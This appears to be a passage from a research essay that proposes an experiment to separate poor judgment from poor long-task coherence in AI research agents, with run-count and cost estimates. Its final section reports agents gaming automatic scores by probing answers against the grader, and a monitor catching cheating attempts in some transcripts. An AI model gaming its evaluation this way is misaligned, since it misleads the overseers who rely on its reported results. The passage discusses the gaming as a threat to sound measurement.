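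Li and colleagues found that a scaffold can also help an agent with instructions on when to change course. They had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly revise the scaffold for LongCat-2.0. The new version included instructions to protect the best result and to check, after every five saved changes, whether progress had stalled and a larger change was needed. Average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the scaffold and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but there was no clear gain on other kinds of task.

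In one run, the agent had been making small improvements to a Python program. After one of these prompts, it rewrote the program in C, a much faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The model could evidently think of the better direction and carry it out, but it did so only after the scaffold prompted it to reconsider.

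## What an experiment separating the two explanations would need

The experiments so far have mostly changed one thing at a time, by giving an agent a better idea, clearing its memory, or handing its coding to another model. To separate poor judgment from poor coherence, an experiment would have to vary both who chooses the research direction and how long the agent works without a break. No published study appears to have done this in full, so the design below is hypothetical.

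### Four groups of runs

The experiment would use a set of research projects about as long as the shadow evaluations. At the start of each run, and once a day after that, someone would write a one-page brief on what to pursue next and what result would be a reason to drop it. In half the runs, an experienced researcher would write the brief after reading the agent's latest report. In the other half, the agent would write it. The agent would do all the other work in every run.

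Within each half, some agents work continuously, with the usual compaction, and others work in segments of a few hours. At the end of each segment, the agent writes a handover note, and a fresh copy of the model continues from the note and the files.

The table shows what each view predicts, using invented success rates of 60% for a run with the weakness and 75% for a run without it:

| Group | Agents lack judgment in particular | Agents are weak at long tasks | Taste is a long-range ability |
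|---|---|---|---|
| Agent directs, continuous | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent directs, segmented | 60% | 75% | 60% or lower |
| Expert directs, continuous | 75% | 60–75% | 75% |
| Expert directs, segmented | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The most informative group is the one where the agent directs its own work in segments, because only the view that agents are weak at long tasks predicts that this group will match the expert-led runs.

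The two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. For example, if segments helped the agent-led runs by 15 points and the expert-led runs not at all, long sessions would mainly be harming the agent's choices. If segments helped both kinds of run equally, long sessions would be harming execution, which an expert's direction does not protect.

Segments might also make the agent-led runs worse, because the agent would favor work that produces results before each session ends. That would fit the view that taste is a long-range ability. But if segments made no difference, this view and the view that agents specifically lack judgment would predict the same four results. To distinguish them, the experiment would need some projects in which a good choice shows results within hours and others in which it takes days. If taste is a long-range ability, the expert's advantage should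 be larger in the slow projects.

Differences in success rates can show an interaction even when the two weaknesses are independent. Suppose the agent picks a good direction 60% of the time and the expert 90%, and that a continuous run avoids fatal errors 60% of the time and a segmented run 90%. Agent-led runs then succeed 36% of the time when continuous and 54% when segmented, while expert-led runs succeed 54% and 81% of the time. Segmenting adds 18 percentage points for the agent and 27 for the expert, but multiplies the success rate by 1.5 for both. The analysis should therefore compare ratios as well as differences.

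### How many runs it would take

Suppose the experiment has to tell a 60% success rate from 75%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of finding one that is. Each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. This works out as 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150.

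The four groups would need 600 runs in total. At $3,000 per run, the model budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, the runs would cost $1.8 million before GPUs, experts' time and grading. An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, with noise from all four groups. Detecting a 15-point interaction would take about 300 runs per group, or $3.6 million at the same rate.

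Recording a score instead of a pass or fail would reduce the number of runs needed. If scores follow a bell curve and a pass means exceeding some mark, pass rates of 60% and 75% correspond to average scores 0.42 standard deviations apart. About 89 runs per group are enough to detect that difference.

Using the same tasks in all four groups removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. If each group would need n tasks when the groups use different ones, sharing tasks reduces the number to n(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two groups' scores on the same task. If ρ is 0.6, 36 tasks are enough.

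The experimenters could also run one agent to the middle of a project, save its files and context, and start all four conditions from there. The branches would share their early luck, which should raise the correlation between their results, and the experimenters would pay for the first half only once. With a correlation of 0.75, 23 tasks would be enough. Each task would cost $1,500 for the first half and $1,500 for each of the four branches.

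| Design | Runs | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, separate tasks | 600 | $1,800,000 |
| Continuous score, separate tasks | 356 | $1,068,000 |
| Continuous score, same tasks in all groups | 144 | $432,000 |
| Four branches from each saved midpoint | 23 first halves, 92 second halves | $172,500 |

The correlations are guesses, and every figure would double if the experiment had to detect an interaction of the same size. Branching at the midpoint would also miss bad choices made early, such as the persona agent's decision to stop exploring after five hours, so some branches should start on the first day.

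Runs can be cheaper. Li and colleagues spent about $100,000 on their whole evaluation, which included 756 main runs, so each main run cost at most about $132. But their tasks had automatic scores, and agents do much better on such tasks than they did in the shadow evaluations. So finding no poor judgment on these tasks would be weak evidence about agents' judgment on open-ended projects.

Choosing easy projects would not help either, because the tasks on which better judgment could make a difference are also the noisiest. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on logic problems of increasing size. Results varied most between runs when a model got about half as far as a strong conventional solver, and least when the problem was trivial or hopeless.

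### Swapping plans between experts and agents

The comparison between expert and agent directions that came closest is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception in small models, with benchmark scores as feedback. The agents started from an idea by an experienced safety researcher in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both sets reached similar scores.

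Every attempt began in a fresh session, with a memory file recording what the agent had tried, so the study covers only the segmented half of the design. We would expect equal scores there if agents choose well when their context is fresh, but also if quick, clear scoring made up for poor judgment, as it may have in TasteVal.

The human ideas may also have been a poor substitute for expert direction. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. For three of the seven faults they worked on, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, which would make the two sets of runs more alike.

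How detailed a direction is also matters. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran teams of nine agents in parallel. A team progressed faster and finished higher when each agent got a different vague direction than a team without directions. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, so the gain may have come more from variety than from the quality of any one direction. In earlier trials, agents did much worse when given specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice. An overly specific brief could therefore lower scores even if the expert who wrote it had excellent judgment.

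Whoever wrote a plan may also be better able to carry it out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* by Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for one task produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. On a second task the figures were 90% and 78%. Sonnet may propose ideas that it can code easily. But GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas, so it may be the weaker coder. Having Sonnet carry out GPT-5's ideas would help separate these explanations.

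Human experts' plans could fit an agent even less well, since they may assume months of work or knowledge that nobody wrote down. One solution is to have the agent propose ten directions and limit the expert to choosing among them. The agents' first hypotheses in the shadow evaluations were sensible, so such a list should usually contain something worth choosing.

Even a direction that suits the agent won't help if the agent can't carry it out, as in the hint test by Garikaparthi and colleagues. *InnovatorBench* shows that an agent's ability to use a direction can depend on the task. When its agents received the true solution, their scores rose on designing loss and reward functions but fell on preparing data, where they tried to copy the solution exactly and their coding wasn't good enough. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, found that models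 struggled to reproduce known improvements in training speed even with detailed hints. On tasks like these, an expert's direction might make no difference even if the agent's own choices were bad. The experimenters should first check that the agent can carry out a direction already known to work.

A good plan also leaves later judgments to the agent. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests whether models can estimate quantities and state their uncertainty when the simulator they rely on has incorrect physics. Three Claude models received a one-paragraph account of the strategy that a stronger model, Astra, had used. Their typical error fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, but they also narrowed their uncertainty ranges, so the share of ranges containing the truth rose by at most 7 points. The account gave the models a better method but did not make them better at judging how far to trust their results.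 The expert in the four-group design should therefore revise the brief every day instead of writing it once.

People can also carry out a model's plans. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either another expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and reviewers who did not know the source of the idea graded the results. The model's ideas had scored higher overall before anyone carried them out, 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6 for the experts' ideas, but scored lower afterwards, 3.4 against 4.0. Because people did the work, an agent's loss of coherence cannot explain the fall.

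The difference between the final scores was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops in score was. The researchers explain that comparing each idea with itself removes variation in quality between ideas. But the model's ideas had started higher, which made the difference between the drops more than twice as large as the difference between the final scores. Scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, so the comparison cannot have removed much noise. If scores on the same research task were as weakly correlated across the four groups, pairing would save much less than the cost table suggests.

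### Branching from a saved state

Runs from the same starting point can end very differently. On one task, eight identical agents in the study by Cai and colleagues finished with scores from 68.3 to 100. A single pair of branches therefore provides almost no evidence of why their outcomes differ. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes an agent that read a test file and fixed a bug, while a branch that read the documentation instead failed. It warns that one such pair does not establish what caused the difference.

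Replaying a saved run makes everything before the change "identical by construction", as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) puts it. Luck can still affect what happens afterwards, which is also a problem for the recorded forks that Pan and colleagues use in Taste-Bench. Each condition therefore needs several branches from every saved state. More branches cannot make up for too few projects, because an expert's direction may help in one project and not in another.

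Cai and colleagues also ran something close to the agent-led half of the design. On 11 tasks, such as packing shapes and scheduling jobs, they varied whether the agent periodically lost its conversation while keeping its files, and whether it continued alone or split into four branches, of which only the best survived. All versions had the same compute budget. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

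| | Conversation kept | Conversation cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Best of four branches | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation helped in both cases, even though nobody gave the agent a better idea. This is some of the most direct evidence that a long history can harm an agent's choices. Ordinary compaction did not prevent the harm, since agents that used it still tended to stay close to their early approaches.

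However, a fresh context did not reliably produce a better direction. In one packing run, one of the four fresh copies immediately switched to a very different approach, while the other three carried on much as before. The automatic score showed which branch was successful. Without such a score, someone would have to use judgment to recognize the successful branch.

By contrast, agents usually did worse after Li and colleagues erased their memory. But that test also erased the agents' notes and stopped at the next version, whereas Cai and colleagues kept the files and let the runs continue. Agents may benefit from their recorded findings but suffer from the conversation around them. If the segmented agents in the four-group design lost useful findings, this could hide any benefit of a fresh context.

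Handover notes create the opposite problem, because a good note can pass on judgment as well as facts. Li and colleagues found that short lists of lessons helped agents more than access to the complete files of an earlier task did. GLM-5.2's own lessons helped it but did not help LongCat-2.0, and GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it used LongCat-2.0's lessons.

To control for this, the continuous agents should write the same notes at the same times but keep their context. Some of the segmented agents should receive only a software-compiled list of experiments and results. If these agents do better than those with ordinary notes, the notes were probably passing on bad conclusions, such as the claim that no detector could exist. If they do worse, the notes were providing useful judgment or context.

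### Grading the results

The authors who graded the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. In the four-group design, the experts who set directions should not grade the results, and the graders should not know which group a paper came from.

Disagreement among reviewers, even blind ones, would increase the number of runs needed. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. If each committee makes independent mistakes, equally often on good and bad papers, it gets about 15% of decisions wrong. True success rates of 60% and 75% would then be measured as about 57% and 68%, and detecting the difference would take about 320 runs per group instead of 150.

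Automatic scores are more consistent, but agents can game them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reports that a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

Even a low rate of cheating could distort the comparison if it differed between groups. An agent that works continuously might have more chance to learn how the grader behaves than one that repeatedly restarts, and its higher score would look like a benefit of memory. A second test that the agents never see would reveal much of this cheating, as long as the experimenters don't use it to choose which results to report.
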